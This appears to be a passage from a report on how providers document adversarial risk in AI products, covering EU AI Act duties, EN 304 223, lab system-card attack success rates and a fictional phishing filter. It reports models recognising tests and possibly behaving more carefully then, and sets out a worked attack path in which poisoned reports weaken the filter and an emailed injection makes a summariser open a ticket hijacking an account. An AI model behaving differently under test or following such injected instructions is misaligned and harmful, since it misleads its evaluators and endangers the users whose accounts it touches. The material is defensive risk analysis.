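Article 9 is more demanding than the Foundation's template in two respects. First, the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, and Section 17 of the Foundation's guideline has no field for either judgement. Second, the provider must test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. These tests must also show that the system meets the other requirements, including resistance to attack. For example, the provider might decide that no more than 1%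 of hidden instructions may change a ranking. But Article 9 sets no minimum number of attempts, so the provider could pass this threshold by testing 20 doctored CVs and finding that none changed the ranking, although the true rate might still be as high as 14%.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires an analysis of the particular system. The provider must identify the risks that system can pose, set thresholds that suit its purpose, and keep the analysis up to date. The provider can write the results on a form, since the Act doesn't require a data-flow diagram or an attack path. Article 9 also doesn't say how detailed the analysis must be, so it can be read as allowing a short answer for every step. But a provider that had written only "moderate" would struggle to explain to a regulator why it judged the residual risk acceptable.

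### What goes into the technical file

Before release, the provider must compile a technical file that demonstrates compliance, and then keep it up to date. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance, so outsiders may never see the file unless an authority asks for it. Unlike the documents that AI laboratories publish about their models, the file is not public.

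In the version adopted in 2024, these parts of Annex IV matter most for adversarial risk:

| Part of the file | What the provider records | What a reader can learn about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the training data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned it | Who had a chance to poison it |
| Testing | Metrics, test logs, and dated and signed reports | Attack success rates, if the provider tested for them |
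| Cybersecurity | The measures in place | Which controls exist |
| Risk management | A detailed description of the Article 9 system | Which attacks the provider considered, on one reading |
| Standards | The harmonised standards it applied, or its own solutions | What the provider measured itself against |

A control checklist would be enough for the cybersecurity part, which covers only the measures in place. The risk management part is harder to interpret, but it probably requires a provider to list attacks as well as describe its process (who meets, how often, and which form they fill in). The whole file has to demonstrate compliance, and a provider can hardly show that the residual risk of each hazard is acceptable without naming the hazards.

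Article 10 also requires providers to have suitable practices covering the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, among other things. These rules address quality and bias and do not mention attackers. Records kept to meet them would still help to trace a poisoned example, but a team could complete them without considering who might want to insert one.

The Act allows small companies to supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce. The European Parliament and Council want to extend this kind of relief to "small mid-cap enterprises", which have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized company. Using the form does not exempt a small company from Article 9, so it would still have to do the analysis before filling in the form.

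### The harmonised standard

Companies would normally learn how much detail is enough from a harmonised standard. If a provider follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282. It is unclear how far they have got, and there is no sign that the Commission has cited a finished version.

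Standards for the Act are generally late, as are NIST's control overlays in the United States. The European Parliament and Council cited the delay in the Act's standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider has to describe its own solutions in the technical file and defend them.

ISO/IEC 27001, the general security standard behind Microsoft's checklist, is a partial substitute. ENISA has argued that because AI is software, such standards can reduce some of its risks if organisations get guidance on applying them. But an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and a company could hold one without ever testing a model against evasion. ISO has also been working on ISO/IEC 27090, separate guidance on threats to AI systems.

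Europe already has a standard on AI security, EN 304 223, published as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It does not appear to be a harmonised standard under the Act, despite the "EN" in its number. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under "Directives or regulations". A provider could use EN 304 223 to organise its work, but following it would not create a presumption that the system meets Article 15.

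### "Shall" and "should" in the British code and EN 304 223

EN 304 223 takes most of its wording from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The Code has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and applies to AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. It would therefore cover the vendor of the phishing filter as a "Developer". The company that uses the filter is a "System Operator", and its staff are "End-users".

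The Code and ETSI's standard are both voluntary for companies, although a customer can require the ETSI standard in a contract. In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow it, and "should" marks a recommendation. Developers and system operators "should" check that their external providers follow the Code, so when one firm adopts it, its suppliers can come under pressure to follow it too.

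These are the main provisions on recording adversarial risk, with ETSI's numbers:

| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a system (5.1.2-1) | "conduct a thorough assessment", and document the AI security risks and mitigation strategies | – |
| Threats (5.1.3-1) | "analyse threats and manage security risks" | Review threat models regularly and "address AI-specific attacks" |
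| New or changed settings (5.1.3-1.1) | Conduct threat modelling and risk management for any risks that arise | – |
| Threats the developer cannot resolve (5.1.3-2) | Developers tell system operators, who tell end-users | Describe the risks, potential impacts and recommended actions |
| Public training data (5.2.4-2) | "document how they obtained" the data, its origin and its use in the model | Record at least the source, date and time |
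| Testing (5.2.5) | Test for security before release and again before deployment | Use independent testers; share the findings with operators |

In the row on threats, the analysis is compulsory, but covering attacks on the model is only recommended. On a literal reading, the filter's vendor could analyse stolen passwords and server flaws, ignore poisoning, and still meet the requirement. That reading fits badly with provision 5.1.2-2, under which developers and operators "shall" design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, because a vendor can't design for attacks it has never considered. It also conflicts with the government's own guide to the Code, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, in which Sotiropoulos expects organisations to follow the recommendations unless they don't apply to their type of model.

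The rules also don't clearly require companies to write down their threat analysis. The clearest duty to document risks applies when a company is deciding whether to build a system, before it has a design to analyse. The later provision on analysing threats doesn't mention documentation. Developers must keep an audit trail of the system's design, but a company could read this as covering versions and settings rather than threats. Sotiropoulos recommends a fuller record that includes each threat's likelihood and severity and a list of mitigations from MITRE or OWASP.

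Some requirements would directly affect the earlier examples. Developers and operators "shall" repeat their checks on data whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which covers the filter's weekly retraining. They must also limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, and assess the risk of those permissions. For the mail assistant, this would draw attention to excessive agency, which all three methods in the email company's trial missed. Sotiropoulos suggests listing every connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them.

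Sotiropoulos lists changes to a fraud model's detection thresholds as an example under the rule on changed settings, so a company that adjusts the phishing filter's quarantine threshold would have to consider how the change affects evasion. A form completed once at launch would not meet this requirement.

### Telling customers about threats that remain

Suppose the filter's vendor cannot rule out that someone planted a backdoor through the weekly retraining. Under 5.1.3-2, the vendor "shall" tell the companies that use the filter about this risk, and they "shall" tell their staff. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a document-summarising app that may be open to indirect prompt injection. Its developer warns the operators, who can then check PDFs before the app reads them.

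A one-sentence standard warning, such as "some attacks on this product remain possible", would probably not comply. The details are only recommended, under "should", but the stated purpose of telling operators is "so they can threat model their systems", and they can't do that without knowing which attack the vendor means and how it would enter. The vendor therefore has to supply some facts about its own product.

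Telling every user can also help attackers. The attacker in the phishing example may have an account at another firm that bought the same filter, and so be an end-user entitled to the warning. In its *Machine learning principles*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to minimise an adversary's knowledge and to weigh the benefits of releasing information against the risks. ETSI doesn't explain how to reconcile this advice with warning every user. A sensible vendor could tell everyone the type of attack and what to do about it, but withhold the test messages that got through.

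The duty to tell people also covers only users. An applicant whose CV goes through a ranker is not an end-user, so neither the Code nor EN 304 223 requires anyone to tell the applicant about unresolved threats. Article 13 of the AI Act is similarly limited, since the provider's instructions go to the employer. As adopted in 2024, the article requires those instructions to include the level of cybersecurity the provider has tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

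### What British guidance recommends about templates

For an organisation with a chatbot, Sotiropoulos recommends a standardised threat modelling template that uses STRIDE or a similar method, with AI threats from MITRE ATLAS or the OWASP AI Exchange. He considers formal approval of threat models unsuitable for small organisations and suggests reusable templates in free diagramming tools instead.

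Unlike the Foundation's entries, these templates give the analyst a notation and a list of threats, and leave the analyst to map the system's data flows. A completed template would satisfy the Code's requirement to analyse threats because it contains an analysis of the system. The Code does not prescribe a method, so the Foundation's form might also satisfy it if the answers were detailed enough, but the form would not lead the team to examine permissions or changed settings.

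The guide also does not establish what an assessor would accept. Sotiropoulos left out how to verify conformity because standards bodies have a separate process for that. ETSI refers readers to another specification, TS 104 216, for evaluating systems against EN 304 223.

The NCSC's advice more clearly favours analysis. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warned that its principles "do not provide a checklist" and told organisations to assess the consequences of a compromise for their specific application. The later *Machine learning principles* repeats the warning and advises designers to start with a high-level threat model and update it as they learn about attacks and defences. Designers should also work out what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how they would notice, since they can't rely on the model to report its own errors.

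For the phishing filter, the answer depends on facts such as whether staff report missed messages and who reads the reports. Prewritten text cannot supply these facts, so the company would not be following the NCSC's advice if it filled in a template without investigating them. But the advice is not binding, and the NCSC offers no grade or certificate for following it.

The NCSC recommends a "red teaming mindset" at regular intervals and whenever the team makes an important design decision, with a formal security review before release. It does not expect every organisation to run a full red team exercise. A small company could follow this advice in a meeting, provided that one person there knew how the product worked and another tried to think of ways to break it.

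## What AI laboratories publish about attacks on their models

A small company that builds a product on an AI laboratory's language model can't see how the laboratory trained it, but it can read the model's system card, a report that the laboratory publishes with a new model. The card describes what the model can do, how the laboratory tested it and which safeguards surround it. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 was 212 pages long, according to VentureBeat. Laboratories revise cards after release, so anyone who copies a figure into a risk record should note the date.

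The parts on prompt injection and jailbreaks are the most useful for adversarial risk. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get harmful help that the model is trained to refuse. In a jailbreak, unlike most indirect injections, the user is the attacker. A company whose only users are its own staff may care much more about injection, while one with a public chatbot has to consider both.

### The cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

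OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out within three weeks of each other in September 2026. In its summary, Anthropic describes the model's resistance to prompt injection relative to that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, so the table includes a result for Opus 5 quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

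| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | Someone who plants instructions in content that an agent reads; a user who tries to jailbreak the model and adapts to its replies | Someone who plants instructions; a user who gives an agent malicious requests |
| Attempts | 15 per scenario for injection; a range of budgets for jailbreaks | 15 per scenario in the test of Opus 5 |
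| Success rate for injection | 8.5% within 15 attempts | Similar to or better than Opus 5, which had 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Safeguards during the test | On for the 8.5% result; off for jailbreaks | Off for the tests of agents |
| Tester | Gray Swan for the 8.5% result; OpenAI for jailbreaks | Anthropic; Opus 5 result from a Gray Swan benchmark |
| Risk that remains | Some injections still succeed | More likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions; no critical-severity jailbreak found |

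Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems withstand attacks, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks in which untrusted content contained instructions to do things like steal data, destroy it or move money. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5%, averaged over the harmful behaviours in the test.

OpenAI's own test of indirect injection gave a much lower figure, with 0.21% of attacks on Astra succeeding. But this figure is an average for single attempts, and the attacks came from GPT-Red, an AI attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. Because Astra was trained against this kind of attacker, it may do less well against others. OpenAI addressed this in one of its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

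The table's success rates for Opus 5 and Astra come from different tests, so the roughly fourfold gap between them may not reflect the models' actual difference in resistance. Both laboratories also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, and its success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The laboratories may have used different selections of attacks, and OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Scaling Astra's rate by the same ratio would give about 6.3%, which is still higher than Opus 5's, but the difference between the tests may not affect every model equally.

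It is also hard to tell from these cards how much the safeguards contribute. OpenAI protects Astra with the model's own refusals, classifiers that look for misuse, and later detection of abusive accounts. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI switched off the outer layers for the jailbreak tests in the card, so the results show how well the model itself resists jailbreaks but not how often an attacker would get through the whole system.

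Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 was more informative. VentureBeat reports that attackers who had 200 attempts at a model operating a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, even without safeguards, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what the model was doing.

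OpenAI sets no maximum success rate for attacks in the robustness section of its card. Readers can see roughly how much risk remained at release, but not why OpenAI judged it acceptable. Anthropic is more open about one trade-off. It temporarily gave Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms, so they will block some legitimate users' requests. In Anthropic's tests of agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated, so a business relying on the model's refusals alone would take a greater risk than before.

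### Threat models in the laboratories' documents

Much of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is instead organized by type of harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Each type has its own threat model, followed by an assessment of the model's capabilities. A separate part covers safeguards against misuse, with tests of how well they resist jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology.

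This combines threat modelling with a risk taxonomy, which sorts harms into kinds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a broader taxonomy in the second *International AI Safety Report*, covering malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on society as a whole, such as on jobs). They count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. A taxonomy makes a laboratory less likely to forget a whole kind of harm. The threat model then helps with choosing tests, because the laboratory has to know which steps an attacker would find difficult before it can test whether its AI model makes them easier.

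Other laboratories combine the two in different places. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) puts threat modelling under safeguards, with a part for biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is separate from the cards. For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, it describes the threat and specific pathways to harm, argues for a series of claims about the risk, lists the limitations and gives an overall assessment. This is closer to a full risk record than a table of success rates is, because a reader can see which claims the conclusion depends on.

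Unlike the threat models in earlier sections, these describe the laboratory's system, and they mostly concern what people could do with a model or what the model might do by itself. The owner of the mail assistant needs to know what a stranger could make the assistant do to the company's mail. A laboratory can't draw the data-flow diagram for that because it doesn't know which mailboxes the assistant can open.

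### Why the number of attempts matters

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an attacker who adapts and combines known techniques as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. One reason this rate still matters is that attackers can try again.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

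1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. An outsider can send the mail assistant 100 emails in an afternoon.

Published results for several Claude models allow a comparison with this formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security:

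| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimates are too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 the gap is much wider at 100 attempts than at 10. Rounding explains some of the gap in the last two rows but not in the others. The estimates are probably too high because p differs between scenarios. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed in 2 scenarios out of 100, and none succeed in the other 98. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, from which the formula predicts that an attacker will succeed in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts, but the actual figure is only 2%.

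This is less reassuring than it looks, because the published average covers 100 scenarios and a company has only one product. A company can't tell from the average whether its assistant resembles one of the two weak scenarios. If it does, an attacker will probably succeed within a few emails.

Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour, because an attacker can learn from each failure. If the chance of success rises by one percentage point at each attempt, from 1% at the first to 10% at the tenth, the chance of at least one success in ten is 43%, compared with 10% if the chance at each attempt stayed at 1%. A company can reduce k by blocking senders after a few suspicious messages, although an attacker can open new accounts.

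Extrapolating beyond the number of attempts in a test is therefore very uncertain. Opus 5's rate was 2.0% within 15 attempts. For an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts and doesn't learn from them, the rate is at least 2.0%, and the formula gives an upper limit of about 86%. That range is too wide to be much help to a company whose assistant reads all incoming mail.

Attacks on many copies of a product are seldom independent. Suppose 500 employees each have a mail assistant built on a model with a published attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, and an attacker sends each of them 15 messages. If that rate applied, the attacker could expect to compromise ten assistants. But all 500 have the same model, instructions and tools, so a message that works on one will probably work on many. The company is more likely to lose none or many than exactly ten, and should plan for losing many.

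A result of zero needs similar care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a product will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. They weren't a random sample, because nobody can sample attacks that haven't been invented yet. The result is very good, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

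### When a published rate does not carry over

The company has to check that a figure applies to the model it uses. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna resisted 97.13% and 95.80% of indirect injections, respectively. Attacks on Luna therefore succeeded 20 times as often as attacks on Astra (4.20% compared with 0.21%). A company that read Astra's card and then chose Luna to save money would have the wrong figure in its records.

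Newer models are not always more resistant to attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a rate of 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which is better than its successor's rate. The comparison may not hold if OpenAI made the test harder in between. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and then adjusted when those two models refuse high-risk requests.

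Cards also go out of date quickly. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October 2026 and replaced it with Gemini 4 Neon about seven weeks later. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports Google's claim that Neon keeps the protections against prompt injection of Carbon, another model in the family. The claim may be true, but a company can use it in a calculation only if it knows how often prompt injection succeeds against Carbon.

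The same model can be released with different safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explains that the two are one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. The security vendor NeuralTrust notes that Opus 5's safety results were consistently better with the instructions Anthropic gives the model on its own website than through the programming interface without them. Most companies build on that interface, and Anthropic advises them to add comparable safeguards themselves.

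Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognize tests, which makes testing before release less reliable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, published attack success rates will be too low. Testing by outsiders, such as the UK AI Security Institute's work on the 5.2 models, doesn't remove this problem.

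### What the company has to establish itself

A company can reuse a laboratory's results as evidence about the model, provided that it copies the conditions along with the number. It has to supply the facts about the product:

| Subject | What the model maker can supply | What the company has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Success rates, with the version, attempts and safeguards | Whether its product uses that version with those safeguards |
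| Tools | Results for agents doing similar work | What the product can send, delete or buy, and which actions need approval |
| Data | A general account of the training data | Who can put text in front of the model, and what the model could leak |
| Users | How often the model refuses harmful requests | Who the users are, and whether they would notice an attack |
| Attempts | Success rates at fixed numbers of attempts | How many attempts an outsider can make before somebody stops them |

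The company can learn least about poisoning. In its one sentence on Astra's training data, OpenAI says that the data are diverse and that it filters them, partly to reduce personal information. This is too little to judge how easily an attacker might have planted a backdoor. The company can write "unknown" and explain that it depends on the laboratory for this information. It can still assess any data it adds itself, such as examples for further training or documents that the model searches.

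Responsibility for preventing extraction is easier to divide between a laboratory and the companies that build on its models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which others could use to train a copy. In an internal test, these attempts succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer ones. OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards, so the figures don't show which change lowered the success rate. Protecting the underlying model is OpenAI's job, and a company that builds on it can refer to this test, but the company still has to consider whether someone could extract its own additions, such as confidential instructions.

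Tools matter most because they determine how much harm an injection can do. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control. It advises companies to limit the agent's network access to the destinations it needs, and notes that permission to connect to a destination covers every operation there, not just the one the company intended. If the mail assistant can connect to an outside mail server to send replies, it can also send confidential files through that connection.

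Telling a model to ask for approval protects less than limiting its access, but it can help. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. With a policy telling the model when to get the user's approval, the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. These tests measured mistakes more than attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well approval would stop an injection. Exame notes that frequent requests for approval can also cause warning fatigue.

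The company should then test the finished product with its real tools and instructions, on dummy data. If none of 300 varied attempts succeeds, it can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. An attacker who sends 100 emails could still have up to a 63% chance of getting one through, so a clean test of this size doesn't justify letting the assistant forward mail outside the company unsupervised. If software outside the model prevents the assistant from doing this, an injected instruction to forward mail will fail however many times the attacker sends it.

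## One product documented by template and by threat model

The product in this section is fictional, as are its ratings, probabilities and test results. Both methods start from the same facts, which makes their differences easier to see.

A vendor sells companies an email filter that quarantines suspected phishing. Users can report a delivered message as phishing or mark a quarantined one as safe, and every week the vendor retrains one shared filter on the reports from all its customers. Anyone can open a free trial account. The vendor has recently added a language model, hosted by an AI laboratory, that summarises accepted mail and can open tickets in the customer's IT support queue, so that an email saying "my laptop won't start" becomes a ticket without anyone retyping it. Support staff can reset passwords and change the recovery address on an employee's account.

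### Three templated entries

The vendor's team fills in three entries from the Foundation for Best Practices in Machine Learning: the motive for evasion (17.1.2), data poisoning (17.2.1) and manipulated inputs (17.2.6). The form has no ratings, so the team adds a likelihood and an impact to each.

| Entry | Answer | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive for evasion | Phishers gain whenever the filter accepts their mail. A customer's competitor could gain by getting the customer's newsletters quarantined. | High | Medium, because staff have training in spotting phishing |
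| Data poisoning | Reports supply the labels for retraining, and trial users can file them. The vendor checks overall accuracy before it releases each new model. | Medium | Medium, because a weaker filter would only let in more phishing |
| Adversarial input | The filter accepted 40 of 400 altered phishing messages in a test. The summariser might follow instructions in an email. | High for the filter; low for the summariser, because the filter stops most hostile mail | Medium, because the worst result is a wrong summary or a needless ticket |

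These answers are good for this kind of form, since they describe actual routes and include a test. The team was also right not to copy the low likelihood for poisoning from Microsoft's starter matrix. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) lists poisoning among the main kinds of attack on classifiers. Bursztein had most often seen attackers use it to try to shift the boundary between what a classifier accepts and rejects, which is what false reports would do here.

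But the team justified its lower ratings with defences that it describes elsewhere as open to attack. It considers the summariser safe because the filter stops most hostile mail, yet in the poisoning entry it describes a way to weaken that filter. It considers poisoning tolerable because the only result would be more phishing. However, the product now includes a model that acts on the mail the filter accepts, so poisoning could do more harm than that.

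### A short threat model

The outside parties are the senders, the users and the customer's support staff. The processes are filtering, retraining and summarising, and the stores hold reports, mail and tickets. Data crosses a trust boundary in four places:

| Data flow | Who controls the data | What changes at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Senders to filter | Anyone with an email address | Internet mail enters the product |
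| Users to report store, then retraining, then filter | Any user, including trial users | Outsiders' opinions change the vendor's model |
| Filter to mailbox, then summariser | Whoever wrote the accepted mail | A stranger's text joins the model's instructions |
| Summariser to ticket queue, then support staff | The summariser | Staff treat the ticket as a request from inside the company |

An analyst who follows the data from the second row to the fourth finds this attack path:

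1. The attacker opens several trial accounts, sends them messages in an unusual style and marks the quarantined ones as safe. After retraining, the filter is more tolerant of that style. The team puts the probability at 0.5.
2. The attacker sends an employee of a customer a message in the same style, with instructions for the summariser. If the first step has worked, the filter accepts the message with probability 0.4.
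3. If the filter accepts it, the summariser follows the instructions with probability 0.3. It opens a ticket asking support staff to change the recovery address on the employee's account to one the attacker owns.

Because each probability is conditional on the step before, the probability of the whole path is their product:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result to 0.03, so on this calculation the vendor could choose whichever step is cheapest to make harder.

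That is true of the path but not of the product, because an attacker whose false reports fail can still send the email. The filter accepted 10% of altered messages in the test, when nobody had weakened it. The total probability of a false ticket is therefore:

(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.075

Halving the chance of successful poisoning lowers the total only to 0.0525, while halving the chance that the summariser obeys lowers it to 0.0375, because every route to a false ticket goes through the summariser. Nagaraja and Bahsi make a similar point about shared "chokepoints" and argue that a path shows where a control would break the chain.

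### How good the guesses are

Published evidence on the first step is mixed. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. In *SpamDam* (2024), a study of a text message filter that learns from spam reports on social networks, false reports reduced recall (the share of spam that the filter catches) by at most 1.60%. Neither attack exactly matches this one. The SpamDam attacker reported harmless messages as spam to make the filter worse in general, while the attacker here marks one style of hostile message as safe. The vendor could test the first step by retraining a copy of the filter on false reports and measuring the result.

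For the later steps, there are measurements from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people wrote emails to make an assistant misuse its tools. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, give these results for its two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| The assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
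| The email got past the defences | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| The assistant called a tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| The attack fully succeeded | 0.814% | 0.337% |

Of the emails that got past the defences, about 1.6% fully succeeded in Phase 1 and 0.7% in Phase 2. The team's probability of 0.3 is therefore far too high for a single email, but it is more plausible for a persistent attacker. If 22 emails got past the defences and each independently had the Phase 1 success rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 30%. The team has to record that its probabilities refer to a whole campaign rather than a single message.

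The table's columns are not successive steps, so dividing one by another does not give the probability of a step. According to Hashmi and colleagues' breakdown of outcomes over both phases, only about 1.7% of all submissions both got past the defences and led to a tool call, or roughly 3.5% of those that got past. Dividing 11.11 by 50.62 would suggest 22%. That figure is too high because most of the tool calls apparently occurred in attempts that the defences had detected.

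### What each document leaves out

The three entries include all three steps of the path, but nothing on the form connects them. Multiplying the numbers behind the answers would give too low a probability. The only acceptance rate on the form is the 10% from the test, so the result would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.015. This is a quarter of the path's probability, because the test used an unpoisoned filter. The form lacks the acceptance rate after poisoning, which belongs to neither the poisoning entry nor the evasion entry.

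A careful team might still find two of the steps, because the Aim of the poisoning entry mentions later evasion and another entry requires the team to find the weakest links in its defences. The team would also need to know that accepted mail goes to a model that can open tickets.

The threat model omits several risks that other entries in the same section of the form would have raised:

- **Harm to particular groups.** False reports about messages in Vietnamese could make the filter quarantine honest Vietnamese mail while overall accuracy barely changed. The data-flow diagram shows that reports reach the filter, but not whose mail would suffer.
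- **Public benchmarks.** Testing each weekly model on a fixed public set of messages might reveal a gradual decline that the vendor's own test data, which comes from the same reports, would hide.
- **Overconfidence.** Whether a false ticket leads to a stolen account depends on how far support staff trust the tickets, so the answer belongs at the end of the attack path.
- **Loss of trust.** After one stolen account, a customer might switch off the summariser, or stop reporting phishing because it no longer believes the reports help.
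- **Warning fatigue.** An obvious response to the threat model is to add a detector for hostile instructions, which could overwhelm staff with false alarms. A detector that Hashmi and colleagues trained on two sets of attack data flagged 65.2% of harmless texts that contained suspicious wording. Adding examples of such texts to its training reduced this to 0.6%.

A longer threat model could cover all of these. For example, an analyst could write "support staff stop checking" beside a data flow, but neither a data-flow diagram nor STRIDE prompts the analyst to do so.

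### The two methods compared

| | Template | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Prewritten questions and what the team already knows | An accurate description of the parts, data flows and permissions |
| Expertise | Knowledge of the product | Knowledge of the product and of how attacks work |
| Time | Perhaps two hours for a few entries, though nobody appears to have measured it | An average of 25 hours per team in the first two years of Scandariato and colleagues' student study |
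| Comparability across products | Everyone answers the same questions | Each product has its own diagram and paths |
| Threats on no list | Found only if someone goes beyond the questions | Sometimes found by following the data |
| Going out of date | New attacks make the questions incomplete; changes to the product make the answers wrong | Changes to the product make the diagram wrong; new attacks can make old paths easier |

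The template's advantage in comparability is smaller than it looks, because facts are easier to compare across forms than ratings are. A manager can put 200 completed forms side by side and see which products learn from outsiders' data, but can't conclude that two products rated "medium" for poisoning are equally exposed, because different teams chose the ratings.

Both documents would have gone out of date when the vendor added the summariser. The old answer on poisoning would still have looked complete, because neither the question nor the weekly retraining had changed. Anyone who knew the product would see that the old diagram lacked the summariser, but a team under pressure to release a feature may not look at the diagram again.

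Test results also go out of date, even when the product stays the same. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on Phase 1 of the challenge to predict which attacks would fully succeed. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.000 on Phase 2, compared with 0.167 when they mixed the two phases at random. A vendor that recorded only the random test would have overestimated the detector, which was weak even on that test.

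### The arguments for each

The main argument for templates is scale. If a company has 200 machine learning products and a threat model takes 25 hours, analysing them all takes 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. Templates that take two hours each would take 400 hours. Most of the products probably don't need more than that, and a completed template is more useful than a threat model that nobody has time to do. The seven developers whom Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed also asked for templates after reading three threat models of their own system.

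One objection to templates is that a list discourages people from thinking beyond it. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists who work on AI security, raised this objection to a draft of NIST's AI risk management framework. Its response, *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, warns that companies will treat a published list of risks as their own instead of identifying the ones they face. The vendor's form supports the objection, since the team answered every question it was asked and still missed the worst outcome. But analysts without a template also miss things. In Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' trial, one of the three threat modelling methods missed prompt injection because the attack was not in its catalogue. It is better to keep the list and add an open-ended question, such as "What happens next if this attack succeeds?"

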